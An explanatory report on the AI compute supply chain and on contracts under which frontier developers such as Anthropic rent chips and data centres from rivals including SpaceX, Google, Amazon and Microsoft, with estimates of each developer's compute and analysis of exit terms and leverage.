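# How rival frontier AI developers depend on shared chip and data-centre suppliers

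## What frontier AI developers buy and who sells it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability. Several of them pay competitors for computing capacity, which they also compete to obtain. Five American companies use the most: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini; Meta, through its division Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI and runs it as SpaceXAI. The industry calls this capacity "compute" and measures it in chips, gigawatts of electrical power or dollars.

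Much of the public detail about these purchases comes from Anthropic. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote in the filing that its ability to build models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) singled out this passage as the filing's main message.

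### From lithography machine to cloud contract

AI chip manufacturing begins with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, and its most important customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one AI chip, and its main version is called CoWoS. Nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Memory is also the largest expense. The research group Epoch AI estimated that it made up 63 percent of AI chips' component costs in the last quarter of 2025, with a range of 54 to 73 percent, as Digital Today reported. Shortages of packaging and memory limit how many chips any designer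 can sell.

Nvidia and AMD design processors called GPUs and sell them widely. Google designs TPU chips and Amazon designs Trainium chips, mainly for their own data centres. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of new AI compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5 percent, compared with roughly 22 percent for Google and about 5 percent each for AMD and Amazon. Companies that want their own chip usually hire help with the design. *Chip Design*, an unsigned online guide from The Machine Behind AI, puts Broadcom's share of that business at about 70 percent and Marvell's at about 25 percent, though these figures are best treated as rough. Broadcom works on Google's TPU and, according to Epoch AI (2026), plans to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, which until now could only rent them.

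Server makers assemble the chips into racks, which go into data centres that need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Power can be the slowest part to arrange. The Information reported that the developer Crusoe was putting up eight buildings for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, on a site that might hold 20, and that the state's grid operator could then supply enough power for only eight. Five companies known as hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about a quarter of the world total.

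OpenAI and Anthropic mostly buy computing power through cloud contracts, the last link in this chain, under which a supplier runs the machines and the developer pays to use them. All the hyperscalers except Meta have large cloud businesses. Specialist clouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale, mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from specialist clouds and rents it out again to its own customers. A developer's payment may therefore pass through two clouds before any of it reaches Nvidia.

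### Who buys from whom

The table below combines the supplier lists in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) with Forlini's account of Anthropic's filing. It also draws on Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) for Lambda and Nscale. The table includes contracted capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered.

| Developer | Whose chips | Whose data centres | Sellers with competing models |
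|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia; contracts for AMD, Amazon Trainium and a custom Broadcom chip | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia, AMD | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX |
| Google | Its own TPU, Nvidia | Its own; SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD, some of its own | Its own; Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius | Google |
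| SpaceX | Nvidia | Its own; some from Oracle | None |

The last column does not show differences of degree. Amazon and Microsoft both train large models, but Epoch AI judges the laboratories at Google and Meta to be much more advanced than theirs. When Anthropic buys from Google and SpaceX, it is buying from direct competitors, while Amazon is, for now, more of a supplier that hopes to compete. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike the other three, own almost none of the hardware they use. These roles can change. SpaceX became a large seller only in 2026, and Meta may start to sell some of its own capacity.

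### How much compute each developer uses

No developer publishes a full count of its chips. The best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each developer can use for research, training and serving users. These estimates exclude compute that a parent company rents out or reserves for other business.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
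| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 processor. To convert other chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses theoretical speeds and doesn't account for time the chips sit idle.

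The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides each year's added power among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales, assuming installation takes one and a half to six months, and then converts the power into a number of chips. It gets the range by repeating the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

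The estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity starts from a competitor's figure. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI argued that Anthropic was short of compute and estimated its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that about half of that power fed Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver roughly 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against 977 for the rest of the fleet. The average is about 865 per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents for 1,377 megawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, yet the spending data would suggest an even lower figure. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, or 42 percent of OpenAI's bill, but had about 75 percent of OpenAI's power according to the memo. Cheaper chips, or growth that came late in the year, could explain the gap.

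Google's and Meta's total chip holdings are fairly well known, but the share that goes to their frontier laboratories is not. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of 4.98 million H100s, of which 69 percent were running. It estimates that DeepMind received 46 percent of the running chips, but that share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta divides its chips between its laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch AI estimates a roughly even split, with a good deal of guesswork. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has stated how many chips its data centres hold, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate of 615,000.

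The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most compute. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's roughly 5 million is a quarter of the world's stock, the five developers used under a third of all AI compute, which fits the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A developer that needs capacity is therefore dealing with owners who have plenty of chips and other uses for them.

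All these numbers are a year old, and the quantities have grown quickly since, so the ranking at the end of 2025 may no longer hold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the revised S-1, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. SpaceX's fleet, part of which it rents to Anthropic, had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

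### Training and inference

Developers use compute to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a very large body of data. Research is counted with training and takes more capacity than the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for inference.

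Anthropic's computing spending appears to be weighted further towards research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. The research figure is hard to reconcile with Zinner (2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* puts all compute and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $9 billion. Research was the larger share in both accounts.

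A developer without enough compute for training has to run fewer experiments and either finish its next model later or make it smaller, while competitors go ahead. If it lacks compute for inference, it has to limit usage, answer slowly or turn away customers, whose fees pay for the next round of training. Many chips can do both jobs, so a shortage in one tends to spread to the other as the developer moves machines between research and serving users. Some capacity cannot be moved. When customers use Claude or the models behind ChatGPT through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, the developer may lack the control to switch those machines to research.

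The other option is to buy compute at short notice, which is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

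### The contract terms that matter

A take-or-pay commitment obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner reports that Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon all set minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", and that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement for capacity that never arrives. Take-or-pay shifts the risk of weak demand onto the developer. In return, the developer secures capacity years ahead, and the supplier gets promised income it can borrow against. The arrangement is uncomfortable for a company whose own customers can mostly cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out.

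Announced totals often mix firm commitments with looser ones. Future commitments of every kind in Anthropic's revised filing total about $895 billion. About $214 billion of that depends on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to find financing, or falls under contracts that a party may terminate.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial fixed term, a symmetry that PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) stresses. The effect of this clause depends on how long it takes to replace the capacity. CoreWeave once needed about three months just to install hardware that had already arrived, though it later cut this to weeks, and a gigawatt of new data centres typically takes a couple of years or more, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*. Ninety days is therefore enough time to drop costly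 capacity but very little time to replace it, unless another supplier has machines ready.

Exclusivity binds a party to one partner, as when a developer agrees to rent from a single cloud provider. A right of first refusal is less restrictive, because the developer may seek offers elsewhere but must let the holder match them before it signs. The holder still benefits considerably, since it learns what its competitors would charge, and those competitors have less reason to prepare offers that it can match. Microsoft held exclusivity over OpenAI's cloud purchases and then, from January 2025, a right of first refusal on new capacity.

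In supplier investment, a seller of compute also buys shares in the developer or lends it money. This gives the supplier a stake in the developer's success, and the developer can use the money to pay for purchases from that supplier. Amazon's further financing for Anthropic, for example, becomes available in steps as Anthropic meets compute-capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. Formal control is limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners", and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the ownership caps as 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google. However, each investor can waive its own cap. Google may also defer part of its promised financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so a supplier can have leverage over a developer's cash without having any votes.

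### Three kinds of dependence

Developers that rent computing capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave or Lambda depend on neutral sellers. These companies have no frontier models of their own to protect, so they have no reason to hold a particular developer back. They may still raise prices, favour larger customers or fail to deliver. Anthropic warns in its revised filing that some of its providers rely on outside financing to acquire chips and build capacity, and that without this financing the capacity may be late, cost more or never arrive. Nvidia is close to neutral as a seller of chips, although it invests in several of its customers.

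Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX compete with some of the AI developers they supply, so each could gain from foreclosure, which means refusing to sell to a rival, or selling on worse terms, in order to weaken it. Forlini reports that Anthropic names two milder dangers in its S-1: these suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs", and they may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business that helps them compete against it.

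The prospect of losing income partly restrains suppliers that compete with their customers, but the share of revenue at stake varies widely. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier with that supplier's total revenue. The share was about 1.5 percent for Amazon, 2 percent for Microsoft and 4 percent for Google's parent, Alphabet, but 63 percent for SpaceX. On revenue alone, Google could afford to lose Anthropic as a customer, but SpaceX could not, at least until it found another tenant. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them another reason to keep it as a customer.

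Switching chip suppliers does not remove a developer's dependence on a factory those suppliers share. Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, partly to rely less on any one supplier. This helps protect it if a single cloud company raises its price or withdraws, but would do little against a stoppage at TSMC, which makes all four types of chip.

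One contract can involve more than one of these dependencies. When Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from Microsoft, it relies on a competitor for the data centre, on Nvidia for the chip design and on TSMC for the manufacturing. Under its newest plan, Anthropic Direct, it would lease chips in data centres dedicated to its own use, with partners providing the sites and power. It could run models there without using a competitor's cloud, but if the chips are TPUs from Broadcom, it would still depend on a processor that Google designed.

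## SpaceX rents its data centres to Anthropic and Google

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI had built for its Grok models. The site gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. This increased Anthropic's total capacity by about a fifth, based on OpenAI's April estimate of 1.4 gigawatts. SpaceX had taken over xAI in February, so the agreement made SpaceX a supplier-rival, a company that sells compute to a developer whose models compete with its own.

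Three months earlier, Musk had publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic" after it announced a valuation of $380 billion. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that he said he was impressed after meeting senior Anthropic staff in the week before the deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the companies had not given a price. SpaceX disclosed it two weeks later in the prospectus for its share sale.

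### Why the two companies agreed

Anthropic needed capacity at once. On the day of the announcement its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for 10 times. Customers had already noticed the shortage. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic counted requests made between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' usage limits, to push demand into quieter hours. (A REIT is a company that owns and lets property.) Anthropic lifted the restriction after it got Colossus 1, and the daily shortage eased.

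The shortage was bad enough for Anthropic to accept Colossus 1, a site powered by gas turbines that at first ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

Musk said SpaceX could spare the site because it had already moved training to Colossus 2, a newer and larger group of data centres nearby. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a less flattering explanation, which Bloomberg reported in June. SpaceX's engineers had run into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, the network equipment was ageing, and the site mixed different generations of Nvidia chips. These problems matter more for training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and the slowest hold up the rest, than for inference, where a small group of machines can answer a user's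 request on its own.

SpaceX could have used Colossus 1 for its own inference if Grok had had more users. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that Grok's user base never grew large enough to fill the site's capacity. The New York Times reported in November that xAI had used less than half of Colossus's capacity the year before. Several executives had then urged Musk to rent out the rest, but he refused until Anthropic approached him in April. The Information reported in May that xAI was getting only 11 percent of its chips' potential. That figure is harder to interpret because it may partly measure how far busy chips fell short of their theoretical speed.

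Musk had other motives too. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and renting out its idle chips let it avoid a possible write-down of several billion dollars. He was also in court against OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. Either motive could have made the deal more attractive, but neither would have been enough without the spare chips.

The faults at Colossus 1 explain only the first part of the deal. By early June the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, so SpaceX was also renting out part of the complex where it was training its next model, Grok 5.

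### The published terms and Musk's account of them

SpaceX disclosed on 20 May that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total over three years. Either company could leave on 90 days' notice, however, so $45 billion was roughly the most that Anthropic might pay and far more than it owed. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from the start of June, added that notice could begin only after an initial three months. The May version, as Willison (2026) quoted it, did not mention this period.

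On 28 May Musk described the arrangement on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, contrasts this wording with the three-year fee in the prospectus. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days. That would have let either company leave around the start of November 2026. If Musk meant that notice could begin only after 180 days, the earliest exit would have been in late January 2027, so the firm commitment was under a year on either reading.

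Musk also said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reproduced his posts of 1 June, in which he said the deal might end or continue at a lower, equal or higher price. A short notice period was thus useful to SpaceX, which could take the chips back for Grok or raise the rent.

The exit clause also helped SpaceX keep the contracts out of public view. US rules require a company that sells shares to file any contract on which its business substantially depends. On 29 May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement. SpaceX argued that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, and that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with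 the substantial dependence requirement" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). At the full rate Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. The regulator released the letters on 13 July, a month after trading began, so investors had already bought their shares before they could read the exchange (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026, *Post-mortem*).

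Shortly after the deal, Musk claimed that SpaceX also had the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm ...". He compared the deal to SpaceX's practice of launching competitors' satellites. Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

The published terms do not support Musk's statement. The *S-1/A* mentions no condition about harm in its description of the agreements. It gives the 90 days' notice and says that SpaceX can reallocate the capacity to "our own internal initiatives if needed in the future". Anthropic's description, in the passage that Cape Fear Advisors quotes, also mentions only fixed periods followed by notice. SpaceX did not file the contracts, so the right that Musk described remains unconfirmed. SpaceX would hardly need this right after the fixed periods, because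 either side can then give notice without a reason. The right would matter if it allowed SpaceX to act during a fixed period or to skip the 90 days, but Musk's post did not address timing.

### How the agreement grew

Anthropic kept adding capacity through the summer. In late September Reuters reported from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the maximum value of the SpaceX agreement had reached $84.5 billion, as 龙 recounts in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. It had risen to $120.5 billion when Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026 and would then pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the rate in the June prospectus.

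The firm commitment also became longer. There are now two main agreements, whose non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either party can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits at early April and the end of May 2027, although these dates could move by a few weeks depending on the exact days the non-cancellable periods end.

Anthropic is therefore bound to pay much less than $120.5 billion. If it gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, it would pay the full rate from December for about four months under one agreement and six under the other. The split between the agreements is unknown, but the total would be roughly $12 billion to $19 billion, about a tenth to a sixth of the $120.5 billion, plus whatever Anthropic paid before December.

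Even so, the rent is very large for a company of Anthropic's size. The full rate of $3.1 billion a month comes to $9.3 billion a quarter. That would have taken 55 percent of Anthropic's total revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it is close to Anthropic's whole compute bill for that quarter. If revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion a quarter, as it did in the third, it will reach nearly $28 billion in the first quarter of 2027, and the full rent will be about a third of it.

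Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, Cape Fear Advisors reports. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.03 billion from its largest customer, which it calls Customer B in its accounts and which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this matches Anthropic's bill for short-term compute but does not treat the two sums as the same money. Most of the expensive short-term compute probably came from SpaceX, since SpaceX's agreements are the only ones Anthropic names that either party can end on 90 days' notice.

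### Google's agreement

SpaceX signed a similar contract with Google on 5 June, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) gives the price as $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, after a period at a reduced fee. The 33 months at full price come to about $30 billion. Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus ordinary processors, memory and other equipment.

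Google was a less obvious customer than Anthropic because it has its own chips and data centres. Alderson points out that Google is a major shareholder in SpaceX and stood to gain if a second large contract raised the value of the share sale. He thinks this may have played some part, but that the shortage of GPUs was real and that SpaceX could build data centres faster than its competitors. SpaceX brought the first part of Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91. The company says an ordinary 100-megawatt data centre on a new site takes about two years.

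Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google could terminate the deal if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors adds that Google would first have to allow a month's grace and could also keep fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee. It inferred from the deadline and the delayed start of the full fee that SpaceX had not yet installed the machines when it rented them out. If construction had fallen behind, SpaceX might have had to supply Google with chips that it had promised to Anthropic. Accounts from late November still list Google as a customer at the full price.

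The table below compares the terms. Each exit date assumes that a party gives notice on the first day it can.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Final payment | May 2029 | During 2029 | June 2029 |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
| Notice possible from | August 2026 | January and March 2027 | January 2027 |
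| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | April and May 2027 | About the end of March 2027 |

### What a chip earns as a rental

Google's contract gives the clearest public price for SpaceX's capacity. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which is about $8,400 per GPU per month, or roughly $11.50 per hour. This price covers the other hardware as well as the GPU, and Google must pay it even when the GPU is idle.

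The June terms with Anthropic are much cheaper than Google's, at about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.30 an hour. The age of the chips probably explains most of the difference. Alderson guesses that Google is renting Nvidia's newer GB200 processors and that Anthropic is renting mostly the older H100 and H200. The October terms raised Anthropic's monthly fee, but without a matching GPU count it is unclear whether the price per chip also changed.

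If SpaceX keeps a newer GPU for Grok instead of renting it out, that GPU must eventually bring in more than the $11.50 an hour that Google pays. Grok's current income falls well short of that across a large number of GPUs. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter, of which $1.6 billion came from cloud agreements. The remaining $960 million or so, which included both Grok and the social network X, would cover Google's price for the quarter on only about 38,000 GPUs.

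Training is harder to judge by this standard, because a chip used for training earns nothing until customers pay for the finished model. At the rental price, SpaceX would give up about $2.5 billion if it used 100,000 of the newer GPUs for three months to train a model. To justify that, it would need to believe that the better model was worth that much, on top of what it paid for the chips.

The rentals could also let SpaceX recover the cost of building the data centres quickly. Alderson compared the June fees from both customers, $2.17 billion a month, with an estimated construction cost of about $40 billion, and calculated that SpaceX would recover the money in around 18 months. His estimate leaves out running costs and the falling value of the chips. Electricity would add little, since he estimates that 300 megawatts of grid power would cost about $160 million a year, around 1 percent of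 Anthropic's original annual fee. The greater weakness is that neither customer had promised to stay for 18 months. SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, less than a fifth of their combined headline value, probably because the customers could leave.

### What happened to Grok

In its June prospectus, SpaceX said that it had enough capacity to fulfil the Anthropic agreements and to train and run its own models, but it also warned that it needed many more AI chips than it could then obtain. The first sign of a shortage came the night before the May announcement, when SpaceX told outside developers that it would shut off Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models within two weeks. Willison wondered whether those models had been running on Colossus 1, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

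According to a New York Times report of 23 November, summarised in IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), Musk told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI research and would earn more by renting capacity to competitors than by using all of it for its own products. In August he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He required some of them to justify their GPU use every week and warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, adds that Musk pressed technical staff to pay more attention to revenue per GPU than to benchmark scores.

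SpaceX also cut projects. In September it closed a line of animated AI companions that Musk had promoted. In the autumn it moved people out of Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla to train Grok to do office work. In November the head of the AI division, Mike Nicolls, disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates pictures and video. He told staff the change would direct resources to more important work, and repeatedly said the company was behind Anthropic.

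Colossus was more than half empty before Anthropic arrived, which suggests that weak demand for Grok made the rentals possible. After that, Musk could compare every internal project with the rent its computing capacity might earn, and the projects furthest from Grok's main work lost out. SpaceX is still building models. It moved the Tesla engineers from Digital Optimus to Grok's core model and its programming abilities, and agreed to pay $60 billion for the maker of Cursor, a coding tool whose data it expects to use in training. Grok's range has narrowed, but there is little public evidence on whether its main models are better or worse than they would have been without the rentals.

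Renting became central to SpaceX's finances. IT之家 reports that the AI division now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributes more than half to the rentals alone. The third-quarter accounts do not yet show that, since Customer B supplied 34.5 percent of revenue and Google had not begun to pay its full fee. It could soon be true, because Anthropic and Google would together provide about 56 percent of revenue if both paid their full rates and the rest of SpaceX's business stayed at its third-quarter level.

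Given that income, Musk has dropped his early reluctance. SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. In November, SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas.

### Who could hurt whom by leaving

Anthropic and SpaceX have the same notice period, but ending the deal would harm them in different ways. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic would lose working machines about three months later and would probably have to bring back usage limits, slow its research or do both. If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, but a smaller share of its capacity, because short-term compute costs more.

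If SpaceX stopped renting data centres to Anthropic, most of the replacement capacity would arrive too late. AMD has agreed to provide a first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, but much of Anthropic's other new capacity will not be ready until late that year or afterwards. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027. SpaceX could end the rental months before then. If the suppliers behind those commitments cannot raise the money to build, Anthropic may need SpaceX for longer than it would like.

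If Anthropic left, SpaceX could lose somewhat under half of its revenue within 90 days, assuming that Anthropic was paying the full rate and the rest of SpaceX's business stayed the same. SpaceX would still have the chips, and while GPUs remain scarce it could rent them to someone else, as it told the regulator in June. The talks with Microsoft support that argument. Finding tenants for so much capacity at the same price could still take a while, and would be harder if other companies opened new data centres at the same time.

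The balance of power between SpaceX and Anthropic is therefore likely to change during 2027. In the spring SpaceX will be in the stronger position, because Anthropic will have few other places to go. SpaceX could threaten to end the deal unless Anthropic pays more rent, a possibility that Musk raised in his June posts. Later in the year Anthropic should have more capacity under cheaper long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX first, and Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term compute with such contracts. SpaceX's data centres will last much longer than its customers are committed to paying for them.

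Google has less at stake than Anthropic because its 110,000 rented GPUs are a small addition to its own fleet, so it could more easily manage without them. Google pays SpaceX $2.76 billion a quarter, and losing that income would matter more because Anthropic could leave at about the same time. Google can leave from about the end of March 2027 and Anthropic from April and May. In the worst case, SpaceX could lose around $4 billion of monthly rent within about two months.

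## Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic can leave its SpaceX agreements in 2027, but its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft run until at least 2033 and commit it to spending at least $276.2 billion. All three suppliers own part of Anthropic and offer AI models that compete with Claude. Zinner notes that they also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products.

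### The three contracts

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the terms below from the amended prospectus of 2 November. The yearly averages spread each contract's minimum evenly over its term, but actual payments will rise as the suppliers deliver capacity.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | TPU | Trainium | Nvidia GPUs |
| Signed | March 2026, amended up to October | April 2026 | November 2025 |
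| Minimum spending | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic rents TPU machines that Google runs under the cloud contract. It also leases TPUs from Broadcom, which works with Google on the chip, and can defer the rent. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the contracts attached to the prospectus, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of the quarterly cash payments. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent during a breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years at the lower rate, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

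Anthropic has also agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google and other suppliers between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity it receives.

Amazon's contract centres on Trainium. The deal announced in April covers more than $100 billion over ten years and up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. That is about three and a half times the total capacity OpenAI thought Anthropic had that month. The contract accounts for only 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue, but Sean calculates that it makes up about 19 percent of the $578 billion of signed business that Amazon's cloud division had yet to deliver at the end of September.

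Microsoft's contract is the oldest and the smallest. It began as a $30 billion commitment, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and has since grown by half. In late October Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic can cancel undelivered capacity, which would save it money but leave it without the chips.

### What the suppliers own

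Amazon has the largest known stake in Anthropic. It had invested $8 billion before April 2026 and then bought another $5 billion of non-voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that it valued its whole holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, made up $146.2 billion of this. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day.

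Amazon originally lent only $6.2 billion under these notes. They have not yet become shares because that would have taken Amazon above its 12 percent ownership cap. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the $83 a share that investors paid in November's public offering. Amazon may instead recover the loan by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, but it would have reason to do so only if Anthropic's shares had lost nearly all their value.

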